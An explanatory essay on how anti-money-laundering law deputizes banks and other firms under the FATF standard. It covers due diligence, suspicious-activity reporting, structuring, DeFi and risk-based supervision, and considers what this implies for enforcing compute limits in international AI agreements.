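# Deputizing private firms as enforcers: the Financial Action Task Force model and international AI agreements

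## What it means to deputize a private firm, and how banks came to be deputized

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) is an intergovernmental body in Paris that sets the international standard for fighting money laundering and the financing of terrorism and weapons of mass destruction. Its members are mostly states, which write the standard into national laws that give much of the daily work to private firms, especially banks. A bank must identify its customers, monitor how they use their accounts and report anything suspicious to the authorities. Some proposals for international agreements on artificial intelligence (AI) would need help from chipmakers, cloud companies and data-center operators, and banks have long experience of what such help involves.

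Money laundering means making criminal proceeds look lawful. *History of Anti-Money Laundering Laws*, a page by the US Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), divides it into three steps. In placement, the money enters the financial system. In layering, the launderer moves it through many accounts to make it hard to trace. In integration, the money returns to use appearing lawful. Most launderers need a bank, or a firm that offers some of the same services, and anti-money-laundering (AML) law exploits that need.

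### What deputization is

To deputize a private firm is to make it legally responsible for detecting, reporting or blocking other people's violations. A deputized bank must look for its customers' crimes at its own expense, and it faces a penalty if it looks carelessly, even though the customer committed the crime. This differs from ordinary regulation, such as a rule that a bank must hold a certain amount of capital, which governs the bank's own conduct. It also differs from voluntary cooperation, which a bank can stop whenever it likes, as when it calls the police about a forged check because it wants its money back. In a government inspection, examiners read the ledgers themselves, and the bank only has to give them access.

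Other companies have been deputized too. *The New Gatekeepers*, a 2020 law-review article by Rory Van Loo, found that US agencies had imposed such duties in the industries that include the country's most valuable companies. Facebook monitors app developers' privacy safeguards, BP has to audit the operators of offshore oil platforms for environmental compliance, and American Express has to watch independent debt collectors for deceptive practices. Van Loo distinguishes these firms from outside auditors, who have less power over the companies they check. An oil company can ruin a platform operator by ending business with it, whereas when the Federal Trade Commission made Facebook hire an auditor to certify its privacy compliance, the auditor's main sanction was to refuse to sign, and Facebook could then hire someone else.

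Banks seem to fall between the two. Their customers pay them, as an auditor's client does, which gives them a reason to overlook wrongdoing. But a customer whom every bank refuses is in serious trouble.

In American politics, the word "deputize" is often a complaint. The Washington Examiner's *Stop deputizing banks as law enforcement agents* quotes Congressman John Rose on how "the federal government deputizes financial institutions". It argues that banks should only keep records, which the police could obtain under the constitutional rules on searches. American Banker's *Banks effectively deputized in Trump's immigration fight* applies the word to Treasury warnings about Minneapolis and the Mexican border, which enlisted banks and money-transfer firms in a campaign partly about immigration. The term fits the legal position of these firms whether or not the policy is good.

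### Kraakman's conditions for third-party enforcement

The theory that most later writers start from is by Reinier Kraakman, a law professor at Harvard. Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, asked when the law should penalize people who neither commit a wrong nor chiefly profit from it, but who could prevent it by withholding their cooperation. Accountants and lawyers whose clients commit fraud were among the main examples. A gatekeeper, in this sense, is a firm whose service a violator needs and which can withhold that service. Zittrain (2006), in *A History of Online Gatekeeping*, quotes the four conditions under which Kraakman thought gatekeeper liability appropriate. In plain words they are:

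1. The misconduct is serious, and no penalty that the state can realistically impose on the wrongdoers deters it.
2. Gatekeepers have too little reason of their own to stop it.
3. Gatekeepers can and will stop it reliably, whatever the wrongdoers want and whoever else they could turn to.
4. Legal rules can get gatekeepers to detect it at a reasonable cost.

Kraakman also considered the harm to innocent third parties, since a gatekeeper with a duty to be suspicious burdens honest clients too.

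Money laundering meets some of these conditions more easily than others. It is serious, and the drug trade flourished in the 1980s despite the penalties for dealers. Laidlaw (2010), in *A framework for identifying Internet information gatekeepers*, observes that gatekeepers usually do not benefit from the misconduct they could prevent. But banks earn money from a launderer's deposits as they do from anyone else's, so they have less private incentive to stop laundering, which strengthens the argument for a legal duty. Detection is also expensive. JPMorgan Chase hired 8,000 people in 2014 just to improve its AML compliance, according to a letter from its chief executive to shareholders that Gadinis cites in *Collaborative Gatekeepers*.

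The condition about alternatives is the hardest to satisfy, and Zittrain's history includes a good example of a case where it was not met. Early file-sharing services depended on a central website or company, which a court could shut down. Newer programs let users exchange files directly. The US Supreme Court's 2005 ruling against the file-sharing company Grokster had no practical impact on the spread and use of such software. Money launderers have a similar alternative, since they can use a bank in a country with laxer laws. Diligent banks in one country cannot prevent this by themselves, which is probably the best argument for an international standard.

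Kraakman, as Zittrain summarizes him, distinguished between whistleblowers, who alert the authorities to wrongdoing they detect, bouncers, who refuse to deal with people who fail some simple test, and chaperones, who use a long relationship to monitor and influence a client. A deputized bank does some of each. Tilahun, in *Legal Professionals as Gatekeepers*, finds a similar mixture in the duties that the FATF regime places on lawyers, notaries, accountants, casinos, estate agents and dealers in precious metals and stones. They must check their clients, which is a relatively passive task, and also actively cooperate with the state.

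Under Kraakman's definition, only refusing service counts as gatekeeping, and *The New Gatekeepers* notes that he contrasted gatekeepers with whistleblowers. The difference matters for banks because a bank that reports a payment may still let it go through. Where the duty is to report, "stopping misconduct reliably" has to mean that someone else acts on the report.

Gadinis and Mangels (2016), in *Collaborative Gatekeepers*, regard the duty to report suspicions as the great strength of anti-money-laundering law. Most financial laws, by contrast, punish a firm that knowingly or negligently takes part in a client's fraud, so firms avoid learning about the fraud. Kraakman (1998), in *Vicarious and Corporate Civil Liability*, describes a similar problem with holding a company liable for its agents' wrongs. Monitoring helps the company prevent misconduct, but it also makes a court more likely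 to hold the company liable for any misconduct that still occurs.

A duty to report mere suspicion partly avoids this problem. Suspicions arise early, before the firm has invested much in the client. A compliance department can handle them without depending on the banker whose career is tied to the account, and a bank can form them even if it sees only part of a client's dealings. This argument is persuasive about why banks would look harder, but it doesn't establish how useful the resulting reports are.

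*The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (2017) is much more skeptical of the approach. It argues that gatekeeper liability only supplements the liability of guilty individuals and their companies, so its defenders have to show that the combination deters wrongdoing more cost-effectively than the alternatives, which depends on many conditions that are hard to establish. The article is about corporate wrongdoing, where there is usually a solvent company to sue, so its objection has less force where the wrongdoer is a drug cartel. Still, it seems fair to put the same burden of proof on any new scheme. Laidlaw has a separate worry about accountability, which is that private firms that take over public tasks are not agents of the state and are not bound by the norms of public service.

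### From bank records to an international standard

The US Congress passed the Bank Secrecy Act in 1970. The Act reduced secrecy by requiring banks to report cash transactions over $10,000, identify the people making them and keep records. The purpose clause, in the Federal Reserve's *Bank Secrecy Act* text, refers to records with "a high degree of usefulness in criminal, tax, or regulatory investigations". A clerk could apply the $10,000 rule without forming any opinion of the customer. The Supreme Court upheld the Act in 1974.

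Later laws required banks to use judgment as well as keep records, as FinCEN's timeline and its longer list of statutes show. In 1986 Congress made money laundering a federal crime, banned arranging transactions to avoid the cash reports, and required banks to set up compliance procedures. In 1992 it required suspicious-activity reports, which are confidential reports to the authorities about a suspected crime. These replaced the criminal referral forms banks had been using. When Congress rewrote the purpose clause in 2021, it went beyond keeping useful records and included cooperation among banks, the Treasury and the police to "identify, stop, and apprehend" launderers, according to the text on GovInfo, the federal government's document service.

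Gadinis traces the anti-money-laundering (AML) regime to Switzerland in the 1970s and says it then spread to other countries, including the United States. Using archives that the Swiss central bank opened after 40 years, Gadinis and Mangels concluded that private industry had embraced the new duties.

Drug money crossed borders easily. At their Paris summit in July 1989, the leaders of the G7, a group of seven large industrial democracies, issued a declaration, now in the G7 Research Group's archive, that urged all countries to fight drug trafficking "and the laundering of its proceeds". The summit also created the FATF, though this was not the main news. The Los Angeles Times' *Summit Stresses Ecological Threat* put the environment in its headline and mentioned that the new task force was to issue recommendations by the following April.

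The account of what happened next comes from FATF's *Financial Action Task Force* (2019), a flattering anniversary history. It cites a United Nations estimate that drug trafficking brought in $300 billion worldwide in 1987. The task force began with 16 members: the seven summit countries, the European Commission and eight other states, including Switzerland and Luxembourg. Within a year the members had agreed on 40 Recommendations for detecting, preventing and punishing money laundering, and in 1991 they began to monitor one another's progress. They extended their work to terrorist financing after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and to the financing of weapons proliferation in 2012, with Iran and North Korea in mind.

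The FATF had only a temporary mandate for its first thirty years. On April 12, 2019, its ministers gave it an open-ended one covering all three subjects (FATF, 2019). It now has 40 members, including Russia, whose membership is suspended, and regional bodies modeled on it extend its standards to about 200 countries and territories.

Each addition changed what banks were looking for. Drug money comes from a crime before it reaches a bank, but money for a terrorist attack may be legal until someone spends it. The sums can also be small. Planning the September 11 attacks cost about $500,000, according to the FATF's history. A payment for weapons parts can look like ordinary trade. National authorities also found other uses for the information. Gadinis lists tax evasion, mortgage fraud and insider trading among the offenses that US regulators have pursued with the help of bank reports.

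### One payment, from the standard to the prosecutor

Suppose a cocaine dealer in Chicago owns a car wash. He deposits $9,500 in cash in its account five days in a row, then asks the bank to send $47,000 to a company abroad. According to the GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, banks have to report cash transactions above $10,000 in a single day, so none of his deposits triggers an automatic report.

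The FATF's standard calls on states to require reports of suspicious transactions, and US law does so through the Bank Secrecy Act. The dealer's bank notices that his deposits are repeatedly just below the threshold and that the car wash has no obvious business overseas. It files a suspicious-activity report and does not tell him. The report goes to FinCEN, the American financial intelligence unit (the national agency that receives and analyzes such reports and passes on the results). An analyst there may find that another bank has reported the same man. A prosecutor can then seek the underlying records and, if they support the suspicion, bring charges.

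The FATF works on governments rather than directly on banks. It does this mainly through mutual evaluations, in which experts from other states review a country's laws and how effective they are. A bank has to report its suspicions but doesn't have to prove them. Each report gives officials a fragment of information, and much depends on what they do with it. Gadinis reports that in the mid-2010s the Treasury was receiving more than 1.5 million suspicious-activity reports a year, and over a hundred review teams from US agencies met weekly or monthly to read them.

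### What an AI agreement might limit, and why chips come into it

An international AI agreement might limit the size of training runs. In training, computers repeatedly adjust an AI model's internal numbers until its output improves. The amount of calculation, called compute, is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single step of arithmetic. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP and leave runs below a second, lower threshold free of approval and monitoring. A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second would need about 32 years at full speed to reach the prohibited level, while a thousand such chips would need about twelve days. Large runs therefore use many specialized AI chips, usually in data centers, and somebody has to make, sell, house and power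 those chips.

This is why enforcement proposals focus on hardware. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a registry in which chip owners and data-center operators would tell a central regulator what chips they have and where. It also describes shared export controls, under which an international authority would issue licenses. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) considers requiring manufacturers to limit how many chips can work together, and certifying data centers to reinforce that limit.

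Only part of this is deputization. A cloud company would be deputized if it had to find out who was renting its chips and whether the customer was running an existing model or training a new one above the limit, and then had to report the customer or refuse service. An operator that registers its own chips is obeying a rule about its own conduct. Under the draft treaty, intelligence and law-enforcement agencies would locate existing chips, which is state inspection. A limit inside the chip is closer to what Zittrain calls a technological gatekeeper, where a product's design restricts how it can be used.

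Controlling chips is an imperfect way to control AI. AI also advances through better algorithms, as the draft treaty acknowledges, so a model of a given ability may need less compute each year. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* points to research at Google DeepMind in which distributed training needed about a hundredth of the usual bandwidth, which weakens the case for limiting the connections between chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* also concedes that export controls appear difficult to protect against a country that later decides to break the agreement. All three problems would give a violator a way around the gatekeeper, and Kraakman's theory least favors third-party enforcement when violators have such ways around it.

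## What a deputized bank must do: identify customers, watch accounts and report suspicions

The bank in Chicago could tell that the dealer's deposits were odd only because it already knew something about his car wash. Much of a bank's legal duty is to gather such knowledge and keep it current. The FATF's 40 Recommendations, last amended in June 2026, list the duties at the international level, and national laws set the amounts and deadlines.

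### Opening the account

Recommendation 10 requires customer due diligence when a customer opens an account, and again if the bank becomes suspicious or doubts what the customer told it. The bank first identifies the customer and checks the identity against a reliable, independent source. For a person this usually means a passport or driver's license. The dealer's car wash is a limited company, so the bank needs documents showing that it exists and who may act for it.

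The bank must also find the beneficial owner, meaning the human being who ultimately owns or controls the company. US banks have to name everyone who holds at least 25 percent, plus one person who runs the business. Suppose the dealer holds 60 percent of the car wash and a second company holds the other 40. The bank has to find out who owns the second company. If two sisters own it equally, each has a 20 percent stake in the car wash, and the bank does not have to name either as an owner. If five partners each owned a fifth of the car wash, the bank would have to name only the person who runs it.

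A careful dealer might have his cousin sign as the company's sole owner. The cousin's license is genuine, so the bank's check succeeds even though the dealer is the real owner. US rules let a bank rely on what a company tells it about its owners unless the bank knows of facts that cast doubt on that information.

A government register could give the bank a second source on a company's owners, and from January 2024 US companies had to report theirs to FinCEN. But according to Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements for U.S. Companies* (2026), a rule that took effect on August 14, 2026 permanently exempted domestic companies, and FinCEN plans to delete what they had already filed. Sanneh (2026) reported in *Beneficial ownership regime's demise removes tool for banks* that banks must still identify owners themselves, without a database they had hoped would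 help.

FinCEN has also loosened the banks' own duty. Since February 2026 a bank has had to identify a company's owners only when the company first becomes a customer, when new facts cast doubt on the earlier answers, and when the bank's own risk procedures require it. Previously it had to do so each time the company opened another account. FinCEN thought the change unlikely to weaken the system, according to the SBA Office of Advocacy, which represents small businesses within the US government. That seems right for a company opening its fourth account in a year, though asking again does occasionally reveal a change of owner.

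In November 2026 FinCEN proposed to make this relief permanent. The rule would also confirm that banks may ask for more information about owners and specify what they must obtain about each one, according to Newsroom America's *FinCEN Proposes Rule to Strengthen Customer Due Diligence, Codify Beneficial Ownership Relief* (2026). Part of the proposal concerns immigration status, according to WilmerHale's *FinCEN Proposes Revisions to Beneficial Owner Information Collection* (2026). A government can easily add questions for new purposes to those that banks already have to ask customers.

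Finally, the bank has to understand what the account is for. The dealer might say that the car wash takes in about $4,000 a week in cash and pays local suppliers. This is the least formal of the opening checks, and the bank cannot verify the answer against a passport. But it may be the most useful, because it gives the bank a prediction to compare with later activity in the account.

### Watching the account

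Due diligence continues for as long as the account is open. The bank must check that transactions fit what it knows about the customer, and large banks do most of this with software. A typical rule might raise an alert when a customer makes three cash deposits of between $8,000 and $10,000 within ten days. An analyst then reviews the account and decides whether there is an innocent explanation. The higher the customer's risk, the more scrutiny the law requires.

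Recommendation 11 requires the bank to keep its records for at least five years, in enough detail to reconstruct individual transactions. Recommendation 16 requires information about the sender and recipient to accompany a transfer, so that the next bank in the chain knows whose money it is handling. In the United States, this "Travel Rule" applies to transfers of $3,000 or more. FinCEN proposed a threshold of $250 for some cross-border transfers but abandoned the idea in November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *FinCEN and Fed Withdraw $250 Cross-Border Transfer Proposal* (2026).

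Sanctions screening relies on lists of names rather than on suspicion. Recommendations 6 and 7 require states to make banks freeze, without delay, the assets of people and organizations that the United Nations has listed in connection with terrorism or weapons proliferation. Many states add their own lists. The bank compares names with these lists and must freeze the assets of any true match, however ordinary the payment looks. It still has to judge whether a customer with a common name is the person listed, and whether a listed person controls a company registered in someone else's name, such as a cousin's.

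### Splitting payments

For a year, activity in the car wash's account matches what the dealer said to expect. Then the bank receives the five cash deposits of $9,500, one each day from Monday to Friday, and the request for a transfer abroad. The week's deposits total $47,500, almost twelve times the figure he gave when he opened the account. At $15 a wash, the business would have to wash more than 630 cars a day to take in $9,500.

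The bank adds a day's cash deposits together when applying the $10,000 reporting threshold, so $6,000 in the morning and $6,000 in the afternoon would trigger a report. The dealer has not triggered one because he spread the money over a week. If he did so to avoid the report, he has committed the offense of structuring.

In answers to banks' questions, FinCEN (2025) and the US banking regulators explained that structuring can involve any amount of cash, at one bank or several, on one day or many. Transactions count as structuring if their purpose is to evade the report. The money doesn't have to come from crime, so a shopkeeper who splits up lawful takings to avoid the report is also breaking the law. If the dealer had deposited all $47,500 on Monday, the bank would have filed one routine form and he would not have been guilty of structuring.

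A customer's purpose is hard to see from a bank statement, and according to the same answers, deposits close to $10,000 do not by themselves require a suspicious-activity report. A restaurant that takes in $9,600 every Saturday may simply be busy. The bank needs another reason to think that the customer is avoiding the form, and here it has several: the amounts are implausible for a car wash, they contradict what the dealer said about the business, and the money goes abroad as soon as it arrives. A teller might also remember the dealer asking how much cash he could deposit without paperwork.

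Nicholas Anthony of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, criticizes the fixed threshold in a letter to regulators, arguing that $10,000 would have bought two Corvettes when the government first chose the figure. The threshold now applies to much smaller transactions in real terms, and most reports under the Bank Secrecy Act are filed simply because somebody crossed it. He adds that FinCEN has published no data showing that $10,000 is the right amount for catching criminals. This is a good argument against the $10,000 figure but a weaker one against having any threshold, since people who go out of their way to stay under a clear line give investigators useful evidence.

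### Reporting the suspicion

Recommendation 20 requires a bank to report promptly if it suspects, or has reasonable grounds to suspect, that money comes from crime or is connected with terrorist financing. FinCEN states the American test as whether the bank "knows, suspects, or has reason to suspect" one of several kinds of wrongdoing, including evasion of the cash report. The phrase "has reason to suspect" also covers a bank that had the relevant facts but formed no opinion, so a bank gains less by not looking.

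US banks have to report suspicious transactions that add up to at least $5,000. The FATF standard requires banks to report suspicious transactions of any amount, including ones a customer attempts and then abandons.

If the analyst notices the car wash's deposits on March 1, the bank generally has until March 31 to file a report, or another 30 days if it doesn't know who the suspect is. The report identifies the people involved, gives the dates and amounts, and explains why the activity looks suspicious. That explanation can be the most valuable part for an investigator, because a thriving business could produce the same figures.

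The bank can keep the account open after filing the report. If the deposits continue, it can follow FinCEN's suggested timetable and file a second report by day 150, covering the 90 days after the first. Many banks had treated this suggestion as a requirement to reopen every case after 90 days. FinCEN told them in 2025 that they don't have to, provided their ordinary monitoring is reasonably designed to catch continuing activity. Banks also don't have to record why they decided against filing a report, although a bank that expects criticism later may want to.

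Recommendation 21 prohibits the bank from telling the customer about the report, which is known as tipping off. It also protects the bank and its staff from liability for disclosing a customer's information if they report in good faith, even if they cannot say what the crime was or no crime took place. Without that protection, a bank could face a lawsuit for breaking confidentiality if it reported an innocent customer and a penalty if it kept quiet.

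The ban is narrower than many banks assumed. FinCEN's *Joint Statement on Suspicious Activity Report Confidentiality Considerations Regarding Communications with Customers* (2026), issued with four other agencies, explains that a bank may not reveal that a report exists but may discuss the facts behind it. The bank can ask the dealer where his cash comes from and tell him that it is closing his account because of suspicious activity. He may well guess that there is a report, but the bank has not broken the rule. The secrecy is harder on customers who have done nothing wrong and cannot find out what the bank has told the authorities.

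### What the bank cannot see

The bank sees the deposits, the transfer, the recipient's name and whatever the dealer has said about himself, but not where the cash came from. It usually cannot tell whether an invoice describes a real purchase, or what happens to the money after the foreign bank receives it.

A bank also sees only its own accounts. Suppose the dealer had taken $6,000 to each of two banks on the same afternoon. The deposits total more than $10,000, and if he split the money to avoid the report, he is guilty of structuring. But each bank sees only one unremarkable deposit. The 2026 joint statement allows banks to discuss the underlying transactions with one another, so long as they don't reveal a report, but they first need a reason to call. FinCEN cannot connect the deposits either unless at least one bank found something to report.

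In a rule proposed in April 2026, FinCEN acknowledged that no institution can detect and report every potentially illicit transaction passing through it, according to JD Supra's *FinCEN’s Proposed AML Regime Changes Focus on Results Not Paper*. A limit on the size of AI training runs could be similarly hard to enforce if a developer rented chips from several cloud providers, each of which saw only its own share of the run, though splitting a training run across providers is much harder than splitting cash across banks.

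### Which firms have these duties

An obliged entity is a firm or professional on whom national law places anti-money-laundering duties. Banks are the clearest case. Lawyers are harder to classify because they sometimes do the work of a bank and sometimes defend people against the state. Under Recommendation 22, a lawyer has to check the client when buying or selling property for them, managing their money or setting up a company, but not when representing them at a criminal trial. Lawyers also don't have to report what they learn under professional secrecy. This division is sensible in principle but hard to apply when a client who wants a company set up also asks for legal advice in the same meeting, as often happens.

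Estate agents come under the same Recommendation when they help clients buy or sell property. They meet the buyer and know the price, but may not handle the money. If the payment comes from a lawyer's client account, the seller's bank may see the lawyer's name but nothing about the buyer. Each firm then has part of the information, which is an argument for giving duties to all of them.

The United States has not gone that far. FinCEN's 2025 list of firms that must file suspicious-activity reports includes banks, casinos, money-transfer businesses, securities brokers and some insurers, but not lawyers or estate agents. FinCEN has delayed until January 1, 2028, the rule that would add investment advisers. A government can also impose only some of a bank's duties on a firm. Dealers in precious metals and operators of credit-card systems, for example, must run AML programs but are not on the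 list of those who must report suspicions.

Crypto exchanges are a fairly easy case because they can identify their customers and turn them away, as banks can. The FATF extended its standard to them in 2019. The standard now covers any business that, on someone else's behalf, exchanges crypto for ordinary money or other crypto, transfers it, looks after it, or provides financial services connected with a new issue. A person who keeps coins in a wallet that only they control falls outside the definition because they aren't providing a service to anyone. In October 2026, FinCEN formally dropped a 2020 proposal about such wallets, along with a rule on mixers, which pool many users' coins to hide where each came from (Pape, 2026, *Fincen scraps crypto mixer rule built to fight ransomware*).

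### Services that claim to have no operator

Decentralized finance (DeFi) offers trading, lending and similar services through smart contracts, programs that run automatically on a blockchain (a ledger that many computers maintain together). Users had about $87 billion deposited in these services in May 2026. Many of the services let anyone with a crypto wallet take part without an identity check. Their promoters often say that nobody is in charge, which, if true, means governments have nobody to deputize.

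FATF's *Targeted Report on Regulatory Challenges from Decentralised Finance (DeFi)* (2026), published in July, says that software has no AML duties, but anyone with "control or sufficient influence" over the service does. Regulators can look for people who can rewrite or pause the program, set its fees or choose the source of its price data. They can also look at who employs the developers, runs the website and receives the profits. Many services let holders of special tokens vote on changes, but fewer than 1 percent of the wallets can hold most of the votes.

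In the Ooki case, a company called bZeroX handed its trading software to a "decentralized autonomous organization", or DAO, whose token holders voted on how to run the software. The founders advertised the change as a way to avoid US commodities law, but kept enough tokens to retain effective control. In June 2023 a federal judge held that the DAO was a "person" under that law and ordered it to pay more than $643,000. Nobody appeared to defend the DAO, so the judgment is a weak precedent.

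The FATF's test is close to Kraakman's definition of a gatekeeper as somebody who could withhold the service. It is somewhat broader, because a person may also count as a controller by deriving significant economic benefit from the service. Profit is reasonable evidence of hidden control, but someone who only collects fees and cannot change the program cannot stop a launderer.

The FATF standard covers services that somebody controls and excludes "truly decentralized" ones. The FATF also identifies a middle group of services that somebody evidently controls but whose controllers regulators cannot readily identify, often because they use pseudonyms. The standard applies to these services in principle, but the FATF accepts that if reasonable efforts to find the controllers fail, regulators may have to treat the service as though nobody controlled it.

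Few countries have got even that far. Of 142 jurisdictions that answered an FATF survey in 2026, 132 had identified no DeFi service in their territory that fell under the standard. Four had licensing or registration rules, and two had licensed or registered a service. This is partly to be expected, since the business is concentrated in North America and Europe. But only 26 jurisdictions had assessed the risks, so at least 106 of the 132 that identified no such service had not done an assessment.

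When a DeFi service has no operator to regulate, the FATF recommends working through the businesses that deal with it. An exchange can check people who convert DeFi proceeds into dollars. Some issuers of stablecoins (crypto tokens tied to an ordinary currency) can freeze tokens even when they are held in a service that no one controls. The operator of a website that connects users to the software may also have duties, although technically capable users can often bypass the website.

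The theft from KelpDAO in April 2026 gives some idea of how much this can achieve. The hackers, whom the FATF believes were North Korean, took about $292 million. Roughly $75 million of it was frozen, and they laundered the rest through THORChain, a service for moving crypto between blockchains. The FATF expects the exchanges to become less useful as checkpoints, because people will increasingly be able to spend crypto without converting it into ordinary money.

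## The risk-based approach and the problem of knowing what is enough

A bank with a million customers cannot study each of them as closely as the Chicago bank eventually studied the car wash, so somebody has to decide which customers get that attention. The risk-based approach, the rule that checks should be stricter where risk is higher and lighter where it is lower, leaves most of that decision to the bank. A government examiner later judges whether the bank chose well.

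### Fixed rules and judgment

The requirement to report cash deposits above $10,000 is a fixed rule. A computer can apply it, and an examiner can check afterwards whether the bank complied, because the deposit and the form are both on record. But launderers also know the rule and can split their deposits to stay under the threshold, as the dealer did. Still, the rule makes laundering more cumbersome, as Takáts (2006) observes in *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”*.

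US banks began filing suspicious-activity reports in 1996, and they have to use judgment in deciding what to report. According to Takáts, the government left the meaning of "suspicious" vague on purpose. Launderers can't easily avoid suspicion if they don't know what will alarm a bank, and banks without a complete list of warning signs have to keep learning how launderers work. But the vagueness also leaves honest banks unsure whether they have done enough.

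Governments can also combine the two by judging the risk themselves and giving firms a fixed reporting rule. Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026) describes a FinCEN order that requires money-transfer businesses near the Mexican border to report cash transactions between $1,000 and $10,000. In September 2026 FinCEN dropped California and Arizona from the order and narrowed it from whole counties to particular zip codes in Texas and New Mexico.

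The draft treaty's limit on AI training runs would also be a fixed rule, because anyone with accurate records could check whether a run exceeded it. But deciding whether a cloud customer's description of its work is plausible would take judgment.

### Why the FATF wants checks to follow risk

If a bank made the same checks on a pensioner who receives $1,200 a month and pays her rent from it as on a company that trades gold in six countries, it would waste effort on the pensioner or check the gold trader too lightly. Strict checks can also prevent the pensioner from opening an account if she has no passport or driver's license.

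The FATF now puts more emphasis on the second problem. In February 2025 it changed Recommendation 1, which sets out the risk-based approach, and several passages that depend on it. About 1.4 billion people have no bank account, and FATF (2025) explained that the changes were meant to give banks more confidence to use simplified checks so that more people could open one.

The standard used to call for measures "commensurate" with risk and now calls for "proportionate" ones. The FATF defines a proportionate measure as one that "appropriately corresponds to the level of identified risk and effectively mitigates the risks". States must now allow and encourage simplified checks where risk is lower, and firms must consider varying their checks with the type and level of risk. Opening an account without meeting the customer counts as a possible sign of higher risk only if the firm has taken no suitable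 precautions.

FATF now requires supervisors to take account of what a firm already does to reduce its risks, because a supervisor who looks only at the risks may push the firm into overcompliance. The guidance that followed in June 2025 is non-binding and offers countries' experiences instead of a single model, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *FATF updates guidance paper on anti-money laundering and terrorist financing measures* (2025).

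These changes make it clearer that a bank may do less for a low-risk customer, but they don't establish how much less. The word "effectively" could even count against a bank, because if a customer given simplified checks turned out to be a launderer, the bank would have trouble arguing that the checks had worked.

### Judging a decision after the arrest

Suppose the Chicago bank had rated the car wash as low risk because it was a local business with modest takings, and an analyst had looked at the five deposits of $9,500 and dismissed the alert. A year later, the police arrest the dealer. To an examiner who reviews the file knowing about the arrest, the deposits look like an obvious case of structuring.

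The analyst saw them among many others. A hypothetical bank has 1,000,000 customers, of whom 1,000 are launderers. Its software flags 80 percent of the launderers and wrongly flags 5 percent of everyone else.

| | Customers | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launderers | 1,000 | 800 | 200 |
| Honest customers | 999,000 | 49,950 | 949,050 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 50,750 | 949,250 |

Only 800 of the 50,750 alerts, or 1.6 percent, are correct. The software is fairly accurate, but there are so many honest customers that even a small error rate among them produces far more false alerts than correct ones. Catching every launderer would raise the share of correct alerts to only 2 percent. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 5 percent to 1 percent would raise it to 7.4 percent.

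Analysts then review the alerts. If they dismiss 95 percent of the false alerts and 10 percent of the real ones, the bank files about 3,200 reports, of which 22 percent concern launderers, a much higher share than among the alerts. But of the roughly 47,500 alerts they dismissed, 80 concerned launderers, or about one in 600. An examiner who starts from a criminal conviction may well be reviewing one of those 80 files without seeing the thousands of correct dismissals.

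The legal test is usually whether the bank had proper procedures. Takáts argues that in practice examiners judge those procedures by whether the bank caught the transactions that look suspicious in hindsight. The bank may not be able to reconstruct what it knew at the time, such as a teller's impression of the customer. Regulators also fine banks for missing a launderer but not for reporting an honest customer.

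In response to a FinCEN proposal in 2024, banks said they feared that examiners would penalize them for moving staff away from low-risk customers, even though by law they should concentrate on high-risk ones. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has since criticized supervisors for a "zero-tolerance focus on process and documentation", as FinCEN recorded in its 2026 proposal.

Examiners have a reason to start with failures. A bank earns money from its customers and could rate almost anyone as low risk if nobody later reviewed its ratings. A conviction is also among the few kinds of firm evidence of who was laundering money. A fairer examination would compare the failed case with a random sample of alerts the bank dismissed in the same month. The examiner could then see whether the analyst had been careless or had made a reasonable decision that turned out badly.

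### Takáts's model of crying wolf

A bank that fears being blamed in hindsight can protect itself by filing more reports, even when it has no real suspicion. This is called defensive reporting. Előd Takáts, an economist then at Princeton, built a model to show how large fines can lead to defensive reporting and how the extra reports can make enforcement worse.

In the model, a payment is either laundering or legitimate. The bank can pay to examine it, and then receives a signal that the payment looks suspicious or fine. The signal is usually right but never certain. The bank then decides whether to file a report, which also costs money. The government sees whether the bank filed a report, but not how strongly the bank suspects the customer, and chooses how hard to investigate. If the government proves that an unreported payment was laundering, it fines the bank.

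An example with invented numbers illustrates the mechanism. Suppose that one payment in ten is laundering, far more than in reality, and that the bank's signal is right 80 percent of the time. Suppose also that examining a payment costs $50 and filing a report costs $100. Out of 100 payments, 26 will look suspicious, and 8 of those will be laundering. Of the 74 that look fine, 2 will be laundering.

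If the bank reports only the suspicious payments, the government investigates those much harder. Say it discovers the truth about 57 percent of reported payments and 5 percent of unreported ones.

When a payment looks legitimate, the bank can spend $100 on a report or stay silent and risk a fine. The chance that the payment is laundering is 2 in 74, and the chance that the government would find out is 5 percent, so a bank that stays silent would be fined for about one in 740 such payments. If the fine is above $74,000, reporting is cheaper on average than staying silent, so the bank reports every payment that looks legitimate.

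The fine can also be too small. Examining every payment and reporting the suspicious ones costs the bank $76 per payment on average. This work saves the bank from a fine only when the payment is laundering, the signal is right and the government would have found out, which happens once in 250 payments. If the fine is below $19,000, the bank loses less money by not examining payments.

| Fine for a missed case | What the bank does | Share of reports that are right | Share of laundering prosecuted |
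|---|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | Examines nothing and files no reports | No reports | 18.5% |
| $50,000 | Reports suspicious payments only | 31% | 46.5% |
| $100,000 | Reports every payment | 10% | 18.5% |

A bank that reports every payment gives the government no better idea of where to look than a bank that reports none. The government's average chance of uncovering the truth about a payment is 18.5 percent in all three rows, but in the middle row it directs most of its effort at the right payments and prosecutes two and a half times as much laundering as in the other two. The top and bottom rows differ mainly in cost, because with the largest fine the bank also pays to examine and report every payment.

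Takáts concluded that fines for failing to report should fall as the harm from laundering rises. When laundering does more harm, as with serious crimes, the government investigates harder, including payments that nobody reported, which by itself makes failing to report riskier for the bank. If the chance of discovering the truth about an unreported payment rose from 5 to 10 percent, the highest fine that still produced selective reporting would fall from $74,000 to $37,000. A $50,000 fine that had worked well would then lead the bank to report everything. On this reasoning, the United States may have made a mistake when it raised fines after September 11, 2001.

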